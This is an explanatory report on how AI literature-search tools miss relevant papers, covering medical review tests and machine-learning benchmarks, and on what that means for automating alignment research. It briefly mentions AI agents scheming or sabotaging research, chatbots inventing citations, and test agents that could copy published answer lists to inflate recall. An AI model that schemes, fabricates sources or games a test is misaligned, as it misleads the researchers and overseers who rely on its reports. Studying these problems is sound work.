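# Recall failures in AI-assisted literature search and their risk for automated alignment research

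## Recall, and why plans to automate alignment research depend on it

A literature search fails on recall when it misses relevant work. Researchers now give many of their searches to AI tools, including deep research agents, which are language models that plan a search, read sources over many steps and write a report. AI agents have also begun to do their own research, including AI safety research. They start from the results of such a search, so their research goes ahead without any paper the search missed.

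### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of all relevant papers that a search finds. Medical researchers call it sensitivity. Precision is the share of returned papers that are relevant. The two measures use three counts: relevant papers the search returned (true positives, TP), irrelevant papers it returned (false positives, FP) and relevant papers it missed (false negatives, FN).

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

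Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is.

Suppose 100 relevant papers exist on a question, and an agent returns 40 papers, of which 30 are relevant. Its precision is 30/40, or 75%, and its recall is 30/100, or 30%. Its F1 score is about 43%, while the ordinary average of precision and recall is 52.5%.

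A reader who receives those 40 papers can check the precision by opening each one and striking out the ten that do not belong (false inclusions). She cannot check the recall in the same way, because the 70 omissions are not on the list. The 30 good papers would amount to a recall of 94% in a field with 32 relevant papers and 1% in a field with 3,000, and the list would look the same in both cases. *Introduction to Information Retrieval*, a standard textbook, defines precision as the probability that a document is relevant given that the search retrieved it, and recall as the probability that the search retrieved it given that it is relevant. To calculate recall, the reader would need to know which papers across the whole literature are relevant, which is what she was hoping to learn from the search.

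F1 weighs a missed paper and an irrelevant one equally, which suits few research purposes. A reader can dismiss an irrelevant paper in minutes, while the harm from missing a paper depends on what it contained. Many published tests also report recall at a cutoff. Recall@100, for instance, counts only the first 100 papers on a ranked list. The cutoff can limit the score. If a question has 100 relevant papers, even a perfect search can't score above 25% on Recall@25.

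### How an AI literature search works

Most AI literature search tools write queries, run them against an index, follow citations, rank the results, stop searching, and write up what they found. Papers can be missed or dropped at any of these steps.

A language model first turns the question into search queries, usually several, because authors in neighbouring fields give the same thing different names. For example, some AI researchers write "reward hacking" where others write "specification gaming". *Structurally-bounded Agentic Graph Exploration for Evidence-Grounded Scholarly DeepSearch* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CRASE that splits each question into short keyword queries, one for each facet. The search may miss a paper whose vocabulary matches none of the queries. *ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for paper-search agents,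 suggests that when a request excludes a topic, models can mistakenly search for that topic.

The queries then go to an index, a searchable database such as Semantic Scholar or arXiv. Indexes match queries to papers by shared words or by numerical representations of meaning. They often cover only titles and abstracts, so they can't match a finding that appears only in a paper's body. The search also misses any paper outside the index. *PaperScout* (2026), a search agent, depends on publicly accessible papers and has difficulty with paywalled ones. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026), a system that writes surveys of scientific topics, queries several databases and merges the results because any single source can miss relevant work.

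Citation expansion follows citations from papers already found, either backward through their reference lists or forward to papers that cite them. It can recover work that the queries missed because of its wording, but how much it recovers depends on which links it follows and which papers it adds. *PaperScout* follows only outgoing references, which rarely lead to anything newer than the papers it started from. *SurveyAgent-HKA* adds a paper only if at least two of the papers it has found cite it. Hazra and colleagues note that famous papers attract links through popularity alone, so a search that naively follows links collects them and drifts toward older work. CRASE counters this bias by giving newer papers more weight and cutting links where the cited paper does not support the citing paper's claims. A paper from last month that nobody has cited yet is still hard to reach by following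 links forward from older work.

By this time the pool may hold a thousand or more candidates, and the tool has to rank them. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, 2026) compares several ranking methods, including one in which a language model argues for and against each paper before scoring it from 0 to 100. The tool then keeps only the highest-ranked papers. If it keeps 100 and a relevant paper with a vague abstract ranks 140th, the user never sees that paper even though the search found it.

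In a typical deep research agent, the model largely decides when to stop, judging after each round whether it needs to search again. Hazra and colleagues object that this makes it impossible to know in advance how much of the literature the search will cover, or to inspect the condition that ended it. Early mistakes also persist, because a weak source found in the first round stays in the model's context during every later query. CRASE instead fixes the limits of its search at the start. It runs one round of searches, then expands to the citation neighbourhood of the results. It still misses papers outside those limits, but users can see what the limits are.

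The first AI search products also followed a fixed sequence of steps. In *From Fixed Search Workflows to Agentic Academic Search* (2026), the librarian Aaron Tay describes the shift to agents that choose their own tools, may take different steps each time and often "fail silently". He asked one such product, Elicit, for papers that a certain article could have cited but did not. Elicit's academic search tool could find the article but could not supply its references, and the request usually worked only if he included the words "search the web". Users had no obvious way to learn that they needed to include those words.

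In the last stage, synthesis, the model writes its report. It may have read full texts, as *SurveyAgent-HKA* does, or only abstracts, and a report of a few pages will not discuss everything in a pool of 100 papers. The report can even list a paper in its bibliography but omit the finding that mattered.

In the 100-paper example, the agent's queries might have found 45 of the relevant papers, and citation expansion another 15, before it stopped searching. If ranking then cut 20 of those 60 and the report left out another 10, the user would see 30 papers and could not tell that any were missing, or which step lost them.

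### What recall is measured against

In the example, there were 100 relevant papers in total. In practice nobody knows the true total, so anyone measuring recall has to score the search against a substitute list, called the reference set.

The list of relevant papers used to measure recall is often the bibliography of a published paper. The tester hides the bibliography, asks the tool to find papers for the article, and counts the matches. Sahu and colleagues call such lists incomplete and idiosyncratic. Authors cite software libraries and famous background papers along with work on their topic, and they leave out relevant work they never came across. Missing a cited software library therefore lowers the tool's score, while finding a relevant paper the authors overlooked doesn't raise it.

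Experts can judge relevance instead, but they cannot read a million documents. According to *Introduction to Information Retrieval*, they may judge only the documents that at least one system returned for the query, so the count omits any relevant documents that every system missed.

Pan and colleagues automated the construction of reference sets. For each question, they ran ten rewordings through Google Search, arXiv and Semantic Scholar, then followed citations up to two steps out. Several language models scored the candidates that passed a first filter, using only the title, abstract and basic metadata. They gave 0 for a mismatch, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a strict match. Only strict matches entered the reference set, and doctoral researchers reviewed and extended the sets for 100 of the questions. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may still miss relevant papers,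 and that judging from abstracts can overlook claims made only in the body. The procedure also resembles the searches it is used to grade, so a paper that no search engine finds and no citation leads to will be missing from both the reference set and the results being graded.

An incomplete reference set can make measured recall too high or too low. Suppose the set contains 60 of the 100 relevant papers. If all 30 of the relevant papers the agent found are among those 60, its measured recall is 50%, well above the true 30%. If only 12 of them are, measured recall falls to 20%, and the other 18 count as errors, which lowers measured precision from 75% to 30%. A recall figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how the reference set was compiled.

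### The plan to automate alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides it into empirical research, which involves designing and running experiments; conceptual research, which involves working out what to aim for and how to measure it; and direct work on particular systems, such as auditing their training data. He considers experiments the most obvious fit for current AI agents. He thinks conceptual work, in which he includes benchmark design, is trickier to automate because it lacks a verifiable signal of progress.

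The case for automating alignment research is largely about speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith worries that AI labour could rapidly accelerate the development of more capable systems while safety work is limited by how few people do it and how slowly they work. He proposes aiming for an intermediate milestone, the "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product, a term from the alignment researcher Jan Leike), meaning AI that can safely do all the cognitive work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Reaching it would not require people to hand over control, since safety could still depend on human supervision.

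The companies have similar plans. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in August 2026 that automation becomes increasingly important if safety research is to keep pace, and that it might one day want Claude to align its stronger successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company is now working toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it expects could also work on alignment. For now, people at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In the LessWrong forum post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls using AI to boost safety research the labs' main alignment strategy.

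Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, describe the plan in stages in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They are critics of the plan and argue that it could produce badly misleading safety assessments even if no agent sabotages the research. In their outline, developers first build agents that can do empirical alignment work and confirm that these agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Those agents then help study the next, more capable generation. This work leads to an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate how likely the new generation is to be dangerously misaligned. If the assessment is good enough, developers start using the new agents, which help assess the generation after them.

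Early on, agents run experiments, build test environments and monitor other models, while people choose the targets and put together the safety assessment. Later, agents also propose new lines of research and new ways of measuring alignment, and they increasingly write the safety assessments. People then review the results, somewhat as a funding body reviews the work it has funded.

### Where the literature comes in

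This outline has no separate stage for literature search, but the work requires it to choose methods, judge novelty and weigh evidence about safety. The harm from missing a relevant paper varies considerably among these three uses.

An agent tasked with making a model less deceptive has to decide what to try, and earlier papers are the natural place to look. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an automated system built at Anthropic that begins with agents surveying prior methods. This use tolerates fairly low recall, because one good method may be enough, and if the agent picks a poor one, the experiment will probably show it. But the experiment will not show that the search missed a paper with a better method, or that another group had already tried the chosen method on a larger model and found that it failed.

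A claim of novelty is far more fragile, because it is about the whole literature and a single earlier paper refutes it. If exactly one earlier paper contains the result, and it is as easy to find as any other relevant paper, a search with 30% recall has a 70% chance of missing it, even if the search has high precision. The agent will then wrongly report the result as new.

For safety evidence, it matters which papers a search misses as well as how many. For example, there might be ten studies of a technique for detecting when a model lies, six reporting that it works and four that it fails. If a search returns only the six favourable studies and one unfavourable one, it has 100% precision and a respectable-sounding 70% recall, but the reader sees a balance of six to one instead of six to four. Missing three studies at random would probably shift the balance less.

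A search may be more likely to miss a critique than the work it criticises. The critique comes out later and starts with fewer citations, so a bias toward older, popular work would tend to exclude it. It may also be missing from scholarly indexes. Bowkis and colleagues cite forum posts, company reports on individual models and a podcast interview, none of which an arXiv-only search would find.

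## Medical systematic reviews: AI search tools against trained searchers

Medicine has better reference sets than most fields because a systematic review aims to find every study that meets stated criteria and documents the search. The criteria usually cover the population, intervention, comparison and outcomes (PICO). A trained searcher turns them into long Boolean queries (terms joined by AND, OR and NOT), adapts the queries to several databases, and follows citations. Reviewers then screen the results, first by title and abstract, then by full text. Cochrane, the largest organisation producing such reviews, requires each one to report its search strategies and give an overview of the included studies.

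Reviewers accept very low precision to get high recall because a single omission can matter a great deal. For a Cochrane review of breast reconstruction, they screened 6,308 records to find 41 relevant publications. *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation*, a 2023 paper on scoring tools that automate these reviews, points out that leaving out some studies can change a conclusion from favouring a drug to favouring a placebo, while leaving out others barely changes the result. Recall does not capture this difference because it gives every missed study the same weight.

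A researcher can test an AI tool against a review's included studies, just as they would against a bibliography. If the tool keeps good records, the researcher can also see whether it never found a missing study or found it and rejected it. According to *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), deep research tools don't record which studies they exclude, so this second check is impossible.

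### Elicit against four published reviews

Elicit, the search product in Tay's example, does show its screening decisions. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) tested the paid version, Elicit Pro, in February and March 2025 using four recent reviews. Two were Cochrane reviews, on breast reconstruction and on vasodilator drugs in fertility treatment. The other two, which Golder had worked on, covered the harms of vaping and the cost-effectiveness of physical activity programmes in the UK.

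Lau and Golder entered each review's question into Elicit, which selected the 500 papers it ranked most relevant. Elicit then proposed screening criteria, which Lau and Golder edited to match the review's own, and scored each paper against the edited criteria. When Elicit included a paper that the original review lacked, Lau and Golder worked with the review team to decide whether it was eligible. They found eleven such papers eligible and added them to the reference set.

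| Review | Eligible studies | In Elicit's top 500 | Kept after screening | Elicit's sensitivity | Original search's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping | 58 | 27 | 16 | 27.6% | 96.6% |
| Physical activity | 51 | 24 | 13 | 25.5% | 98.0% |
| Fertility treatment | 52 | 40 | 36 | 69.2% | 92.3% |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 24 | 16 | 35.6% | 91.1% |

Elicit's sensitivity averaged 39.5%, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. Lau and Golder say a search for a systematic review should reach at least 90%. Elicit's precision was higher, at 41.8% compared with 7.55%, so its users would have had far less irrelevant material to read.

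Elicit missed 125 eligible studies. It rejected 34 of them at screening, and the other 91 were not in its top 500 results. Of those 91, 76 were in Semantic Scholar, the index Elicit searched, so missing coverage explains at most 15. Lau and Golder therefore blame the way Elicit searched. They also found that its screening was erratic. Elicit accepted nine papers from before 2015 despite an explicit date limit, and it gave two copies of the same paper different scores, accepting one and rejecting the other.

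The trained searchers also missed 11 studies that Elicit found. Four were fertility trials absent from both MEDLINE and Embase, two of the main medical databases. Another, on physical activity, was in a database the reviewers had searched, but their filter for economic studies removed it. Because Elicit and the conventional searches missed different studies, Lau and Golder recommend Elicit as a supplement. Both sensitivity figures are probably somewhat too high, since the reference set lacks any study that both approaches missed.

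Lau and Golder suggest that Elicit did best on fertility treatment because drug reviews have clear criteria, and worst on the two public health reviews because their criteria were more ambiguous. If so, alignment research could be hard for such tools, since its terms are still changing and it has no equivalent of PICO. But Elicit also did badly on breast reconstruction, where the criteria were clear, and four reviews are too few to tell. Lau and Golder name GPT-3 as Elicit's underlying model, but their source is a 2023 product review, so the version they tested may have used a newer model.

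### Chatbots and AI-written queries up to 2025

Earlier tests of general chatbots gave worse results. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton et al., 2025) reviewed 19 evaluations found through a search in January 2025. Only three tested searching, using ChatGPT, Bing AI and Perplexity. The AI searches missed 68% to 96% of the relevant studies, with a median of 91%.

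That median is based on nine results, five of which come from one evaluation that ran the same 112 searches with five different ChatGPT prompts. The best prompt missed 68% of studies and the worst missed 92%. The human searches missed none because their results were the reference set. Most of the 19 evaluations had a high or unclear risk of bias. In some, the testers already knew the right answers or adjusted their prompts to improve the results, which would tend to make the AI look better. But these chatbots date from 2023 and 2024, so the 91% is weak evidence about current systems.

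*Large Language Models in der systematischen Literaturrecherche* (Klerings, 2025) reviews evidence up to the end of August 2025, including the review by Clark and colleagues. It distinguishes between asking a model to write a database query and asking an AI tool to return papers directly. When general models wrote queries without further training, average recall ranged from 4% to 43.6% across studies, compared with a median of 88% for human-written strategies. In two pilot studies, models trained specifically to write queries achieved recall above 90%, but precision fell to 0.15% in one and 0.03% in the other. At 0.03%, a reviewer would go through more than 3,000 records for each relevant study.

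Klerings reports average recall of 19.6% to 43.5% for Elicit and Consensus, a similar product, both of which return papers directly. In one study, Elicit also returned different results when given the same prompt again. She concludes that researchers should use AI search only alongside established methods, because it finds too little on its own and others can't reproduce the results.

A later summary, *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026), reported similar figures. It presented a review for a US government health research agency, with evidence up to October 2025. Across 18 studies of AI search, median recall was 17%, and individual results ranged from 0% to 97%.

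Part of that spread probably comes from the input the testers gave the tools. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) describes a language-model pipeline that builds search strategies from PICO descriptions of 81 published reviews. With descriptions from an existing dataset, average recall was 62%, and 18 strategies found none of the target studies. When the researchers used their own prompt to extract the descriptions, average recall rose to 87%, and only three strategies found nothing. Both sets of descriptions came from finished reviews, though, which someone starting a new review would not have.

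Adam notes that researchers can evaluate search automation only in retrospect, against studies already known to belong in a review. A tool with web access could therefore open the published review during the test and copy its list of included studies, which would make its recall look better than it would on a new question.

### Elicit's own figure of 95%

In a May 2026 product announcement, Elicit reported that one semantic search, which matches papers by meaning instead of exact words, retrieved 95% of the included studies when the company tested it on 888 Cochrane reviews. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a November 2026 conference abstract by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, also reports 95.0% recall for 888 Cochrane reviews. Four of the eight authors work at Elicit and four at Pfizer. The matching numbers suggest that both documents describe the same test, so the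 abstract is not independent confirmation.

Tang and colleagues used the title of each review as the query and checked the search results for the studies included in that review. They counted only the 7,532 included studies with a resolvable DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication. They calculated recall for each review and averaged it across reviews. The abstract doesn't give the number of search results they counted or the precision of the search.

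Elicit's other published test shows the effect of that number. In 2026, Elicit ran its updated search on 5,486 questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark in which experts list papers sufficient to answer each question. The search found 39.0% of those papers in the first 10 results, 60.3% in the first 50 and 70.8% in the first 200. It had the highest recall of the six systems tested at every cutoff. Google Scholar reached 50.2% at 200 results. The experts' lists were not exhaustive, so a search could miss a listed paper and still return another that answered the question equally well.

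| | Lau and Golder | Tang and colleagues (company figures) | Elicit on BioASQ (company figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Elicit Pro, February and March 2025 | AI workflow reported in 2026 | Updated Elicit search, 2026 |
| Query | Question based on the review's PICO | Title of the finished review | Expert's question |
| Results counted | Top 500, then AI screening | Not stated | Top 50 and top 200 |
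| Reference set | Studies in four reviews, plus 11 found by Elicit | Studies with a DOI in 888 Cochrane reviews | Papers sufficient to answer 5,486 questions |
| Recall | 39.5% | 95.0% | 60.3% and 70.8% |

Some of the gap between 39.5% and 95% exists because Lau and Golder counted losses from both searching and screening, while the company counted only losses from searching. Before screening, Elicit's top 500 results contained 104 of the 195 publications in the four original reviews, or 53%. For the two Cochrane reviews, the closest match to the company's test, they contained 56 of 89, or 63%.

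The query's wording probably explains less. For the breast reconstruction review, Lau and Golder's query was close to the Cochrane title with the outcomes added, but fewer than half of the included publications appeared in the top 500 results.

The cutoff could explain more. *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, a review that used Elicit in 2026, describes reports that ranked up to 1,000 records in February and 5,000 in July. Elicit now lets users gather up to 40,000 papers. A longer list catches more of the relevant studies, but someone has to screen it. The reviews in the company's test had about eight or nine qualifying studies each. If the test's cutoff was 5,000, the search would have returned roughly 600 records for every relevant study.

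The small size of those reviews may also have raised the average. Lau and Golder's reviews included between 41 and 56 publications. In the company's test, a review with three studies counted as much as one with 60, so poor recall on a few large reviews would barely lower the average. Leaving out studies without a DOI probably raised it too, if those studies are harder to find.

Elicit has also changed since early 2025, and some of the improvement is likely real, but it is impossible to say how much without the cutoff. The 95% is plausible as the share of included studies that appear somewhere in a long list of results. A reader of an Elicit report may see a smaller share of the relevant literature, because later steps can drop papers and each report draws on at most 200. Elicit acknowledges that semantic search is less transparent and reproducible than keyword search, and recommends running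 both.

### Searching and screening

AI does much better at screening, which begins after the search has produced a fixed set of records. The model reads each title and abstract and decides whether the study meets the criteria, so it doesn't have to predict the wording of papers it hasn't seen.

The best-known example is otto-SR, an unreleased system for automating reviews. Its developers' preprint, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, reports a screening test on 32,357 citations from five reviews. The system kept 96.7% of the eligible studies, while human researchers kept 81.7%. Both rejected about 98% of the ineligible ones. The system uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*. Company figures for the Elicit workflow are similar, with Tang and colleagues reporting 96.9% sensitivity for abstract screening and 99.5% for full-text screening.

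Klerings points out that the otto-SR preprint tests only screening and data extraction, although the product is advertised as doing "end-to-end" reviews. Elicit's first evaluation of its own review product, in March 2025, had the same limitation. A reader who sees "97% sensitivity" in such material could easily mistake it for the share of the literature that the tool finds.

The distinction matters because losses at each stage compound. In Lau and Golder's test, 56% of all eligible studies reached the top 500 and 70% of those passed screening, which left 39% of the eligible studies. If Elicit had screened with 97% sensitivity, that share would still have been only 54%.

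One way to avoid this is to skip the selective search and have a model read every record. *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* describes a 2025 experiment in which a GPT model read the title and abstract of every article in a set of PubMed records to identify randomised trials. The model missed none, while Cochrane's standard search filter missed one. The records all came from one month and one keyword, "diabetes", so the experiment did not test whether this approach finds papers that use unexpected terms. Reading a whole field this way would also cost far more.

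Screening isn't reliable enough to leave unchecked, either. In the older evaluations that Clark and colleagues collected, AI wrongly rejected a median of 28% of eligible studies. *AI-Assisted Systematic Review* (Sung, Altahsh and Garrison, 2026) used the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Thinking to rank 144,120 abstracts from the searches behind 25 Cochrane reviews. The model placed 79.4% of the main publications in the top 15%. But it ranked one below 89% of all the abstracts, so a reviewer who wanted every study would still have had to read nearly everything. Average sensitivity can hide a few misses this bad.

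### What trained searchers miss

The original reviews are imperfect too, which complicates their use as reference sets. The developers of otto-SR used it to redo and update 12 Cochrane reviews, and their preprint reports 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals. Some of the extra studies may be newer. An earlier version of the abstract, which the library news site infoDOCKET posted under the same title in June 2025, reported a median of two studies per review that the original authors had probably missed.

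Those omissions affected the results. After human reviewers checked otto-SR's output, the new analyses produced statistically significant effects in two reviews that had originally found none, and a significant effect in a third review disappeared.

Estimates of how many eligible studies human screeners miss vary widely. The human researchers in the otto-SR test missed 18%, but other estimates are about 3% when two people check each record and 13% when one person does. Elicit puts the sensitivity of paired human reviewers at 98% on abstracts. The otto-SR comparison may therefore understate how many eligible studies a well-run review team would find.

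These figures again concern screening, and there is less evidence about human searching. The human-written strategies in Klerings's overview had a median recall of 88% (range 65% to 100%), and Lau and Golder's four averaged 94.5%. According to *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings*, a survey of published reviews and protocols found that review authors rarely test the sensitivity of their own searches, although statistical methods can estimate how many studies were missed.

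An automated comparison would have counted Elicit's 11 additional studies as false inclusions because the original reviews did not include them. But even if the original reviews missed some studies, Elicit failed to return most of the eligible studies that Lau and Golder knew about.

### Tests with newer models

Medical tests of AI search tools lag well behind model releases. Several tests published in the second half of 2026 still used GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, and comparable tests of models from late 2026 do not seem to have appeared yet. Those newer models may search considerably better, but the medical evidence can't show by how much.

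The GPT-5 results are mixed. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (July 2026) compared ChatGPT-5, Elicit, Consensus, Scite and PubMed on four cardiology topics. Three specialists rated the results without knowing which tool had produced them. ChatGPT-5 did best, returning 60% of the references the specialists considered most important. But the clinical studies it found had only a 42% overlap with those in human systematic reviews, and it invented citations when asked for long lists.

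Repeating a search may not return the same papers. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* describes an October 2026 comparison that ran two prompts three times each on six chat tools. Most of the tools were very inconsistent in the papers they cited. The test was small, but Klerings had reported the same problem for Elicit a year earlier.

*Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* compared GPT-5's Auto, Agent and Deep Research modes with human reviewers. The human reviewers found eight relevant systematic reviews in PubMed, while each GPT-5 mode found only two of them. None of the modes invented a source in this task, and Deep Research wrote the best-structured summaries despite missing six of the eight reviews.

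## TaxoBench and RollingEval: why measured recall ranges from 20% to 80%

Machine learning has nothing like the Cochrane reviews, so tests of search agents in the field usually use the papers cited by a survey or article as the reference set. In one such test from 2026, the best agent found 21% of the cited papers, while in another from the same year, a search pipeline found more than 80%. Most of the gap comes from how many papers the testers counted and what they gave each system to start with.

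### Seven agents given only a topic

*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on 72 highly cited surveys of language-model research. Each survey contains a taxonomy, a branching diagram that sorts the field into topics and subtopics. Annotators with doctorates matched the papers each survey cites to the branches of its taxonomy, which produced a reference set of 3,815 papers, an average of 53 per survey.

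In November and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues gave seven commercial deep research agents the title of each survey as a topic. They asked the agents to collect relevant papers and organise them into a taxonomy of their own. Recall was the share of the survey's papers that appeared anywhere in the result.

| Agent | Recall | Precision | Reference papers found per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI's Deep Research) | 20.92% | 29.29% | 11.1 |
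| Gemini | 15.23% | 18.92% | 8.1 |
| Grok | 12.82% | 29.35% | 6.8 |
| Perplexity | 6.61% | 7.47% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek | 4.61% | 14.26% | 2.4 |
| Qwen | 4.35% | 7.83% | 2.3 |
| Doubao | 3.15% | 3.83% | 1.7 |

The figure for o3 is slightly high, since its average over three repeated runs was 17.76%. A system built on these agents could run one several times with different prompts and pool the results, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that any such system's recall is capped at 21%.

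The agents received different instructions. DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao, the three with the lowest recall, were allowed to list only papers with an arXiv version. Because of a template error, Gemini's prompt described the field as language-model alignment regardless of the survey's topic. Either difference could have affected the ranking.

No prompt included a request for an exhaustive list or a target length. The agents were instructed to include only titles they were confident existed, which may have encouraged short lists. The prompts also had no date limit, so an agent could reasonably have filled its list with papers newer than the survey, which could not count towards recall.

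Short lists also cap recall, as a cutoff does. *Lacuna* (2026), which describes a research-mapping system for machine learning, includes a similar test on 25 surveys. The surveys cited about 140 papers each, while the agents' reports cited between 6 and 16. Even with perfect precision, a report citing 16 papers would have a recall of about 11%. The limit was much looser in TaxoBench, where the o3 agent listed 35 papers per survey, enough for a recall of about 67% if all of them had been in the reference set.

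### Longer lists from newer agents

Zhang and colleagues later repeated the test with three newer agents, GPT-5.6-sol, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3. They replaced the source survey's title with a neutral description of the topic, because current agents can find the survey from its exact title. They also told the agents not to copy existing surveys. They kept the rest of the prompt the same, so they still didn't ask for an exhaustive list.

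They produced longer lists anyway. Kimi-K3 listed 66 papers per survey and reached 20.89% recall, GPT-5.6-sol listed 94 and reached 23.75%, and Qwen3.8-Max listed 171 and reached 25.14%. About 13 of Qwen3.8-Max's 171 papers were in the reference set, compared with 11 of o3's 35. The comparison is rough because the prompts and agents differed, but it suggests that asking for more papers would have helped only a little.

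The instruction not to copy surveys may have lowered recall, since a person new to a topic would normally start with the reference lists of existing surveys. In the original test, though, the agents seem to have made little use of those references. They listed the source survey in 119 of 504 runs, and 77 of those 119 were Qwen's. Qwen found only 4.35% of the papers, although the survey it had located cited all of them.

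A system designed for finding papers did about as well as the general agents. *WisPaper* (Ju, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which turns a request into several queries and a checklist, then checks every candidate against the checklist. Given only the topic, it reached 22.26% recall on TaxoBench. Several of its developers also worked on the benchmark. They list alignment as one of the benchmark's subfields, so these results are among the closest available to the searches an automated alignment researcher would run.

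### 80% of the citations, among 10,000 candidates

Sahu and colleagues built the other test, RollingEval-Jun25, from 250 computer science papers submitted to arXiv in June 2025. They chose that month because the training data of every model they tested ended before then. For each of these query papers, a system has to find the works the paper cites, about 37 on average.

Their pipeline has a language model write ten search queries and sends them to arXiv, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work. It then follows the reference lists of the results up to three steps out and ranks everything it has collected. With the best of their ranking methods, recall rose with the number of papers counted:

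| Papers counted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.6% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 51.9% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | above 80% | about 0.3% |

The last precision figure follows from the others, since 80% of 37 papers is about 30. A reader would have to screen roughly 340 candidates for each cited paper. The Cochrane reviewers of breast reconstruction screened about 150 records for each relevant publication.

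The 80% is therefore the share of the reference set found anywhere in a huge pool, and the 21% is the share found in a list short enough to read. At similar list lengths, the two tests give similar results. The pipeline's recall was 22.2% at 100 papers, and GPT-5.6-sol's recall on TaxoBench was 23.75% with 94 papers. The closeness is partly chance, because the reference sets differ, but the 80% and 21% no longer appear to contradict each other.

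The pool is still a large improvement on keyword search alone. Without citation expansion or ranking, the same kind of search levelled off near 15% recall, even when Sahu and colleagues counted about 100,000 candidates. Ranking hardly matters at that depth, so the rise from 15% to more than 80% must come mainly from following references. A system that could screen 10,000 abstracts accurately would benefit from most of that rise, but the ranking methods tested here could not, since they left nearly half the cited papers outside the first 1,000.

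### What the pipeline knows about the paper

Sahu and colleagues say their pipeline takes in the full query paper, without its bibliography and in-text citations. But in their published prompt for writing search queries, they describe the input as an abstract, so the full text may matter more in ranking, where the methods compare it with each candidate's title and abstract.

Even with its citations removed, a finished paper contains many clues to what it cites. It typically names the datasets it uses and the methods it compares itself with, and its wording reflects what the authors learned from their reading. The RollingEval result therefore applies better to a researcher checking a finished draft for missing citations than to one starting a project with a question and perhaps a few known papers.

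The bibliography might also re-enter the pool through citation expansion. The pipeline searches arXiv, which hosts the query papers, using queries based on their contents. If a query paper appears among the first results, following its references adds its entire bibliography to the pool. The published algorithm has no step that excludes the query paper. One ranking prompt does tell the model to score a duplicate of the query paper 0, but that would lower only the paper's own rank, not the ranks of the references it had already supplied. Sahu and colleagues don't report whether or how often this happened, so its effect on the 80% is unknown.

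*ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) measured how much difference this kind of information makes. For 207 recent computer science papers, 184 lead authors approved or rewrote a description of each project's central question as it stood before the main findings, along with narrower questions from particular subfields. They then marked which earlier papers had helped the project or could have helped it. A search system gets one of these questions and has to find the marked papers in a collection of about 191,000, all older than the project's own paper.

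In one experiment, Kim and colleagues kept the agent and the collection the same and changed only what the agent knew about the finished paper. The figures are the share of useful papers in its first 20 results.

| What the agent had | Central question | Subfield questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 39% | 47% |
| Title and abstract of the finished paper | 50% | 49% |
| Bibliography of the finished paper | 74% | 57% |

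For the central question, the title and abstract added 11 percentage points to recall, and the bibliography added 35. The bibliography contained about 95% of the papers the agent was looking for, so the 35-point gain shows how much a leak could raise recall. The gains were much smaller for the subfield questions, partly because many of the useful papers were not in the bibliography.

These scores are higher than TaxoBench's, but the search was also easier because the collection was a small fraction of arXiv and each central question had only about three papers to find. Better models may help. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached about 51% recall overall in the first 20 results, but the evidence is unclear because the model may have seen the finished papers in training.

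### Citation lists as reference sets

To test how well bibliographies serve as reference sets, Sahu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, rate each cited paper's relevance to the paper citing it on a scale from 0 to 5. The model read the full text of the citing paper and the title and abstract of the cited one. Only 51% of the human citations scored 3 or more, which Sahu and colleagues describe as at least moderately relevant. In lists of the same length from the two best AI ranking methods, 86% and 88% of the papers scored 3 or more.

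The low scorers include PyTorch, a software library cited in a paper on language model safety, and ImageNet, an image collection cited in work on recognising the phases of surgery. Both citations are proper, but a reader would learn little about either topic from the cited papers.

The 51% depends heavily on the cutoff for relevance. Most of the remaining human citations, 38% of the total, scored exactly 2, which the scoring guide defines as covering the query paper's subject as a secondary element. If those count as relevant, the human share rises to about 90% and the AI shares to 98% or more. The gap between human and AI citations shrinks from about 35 percentage points to less than 10.

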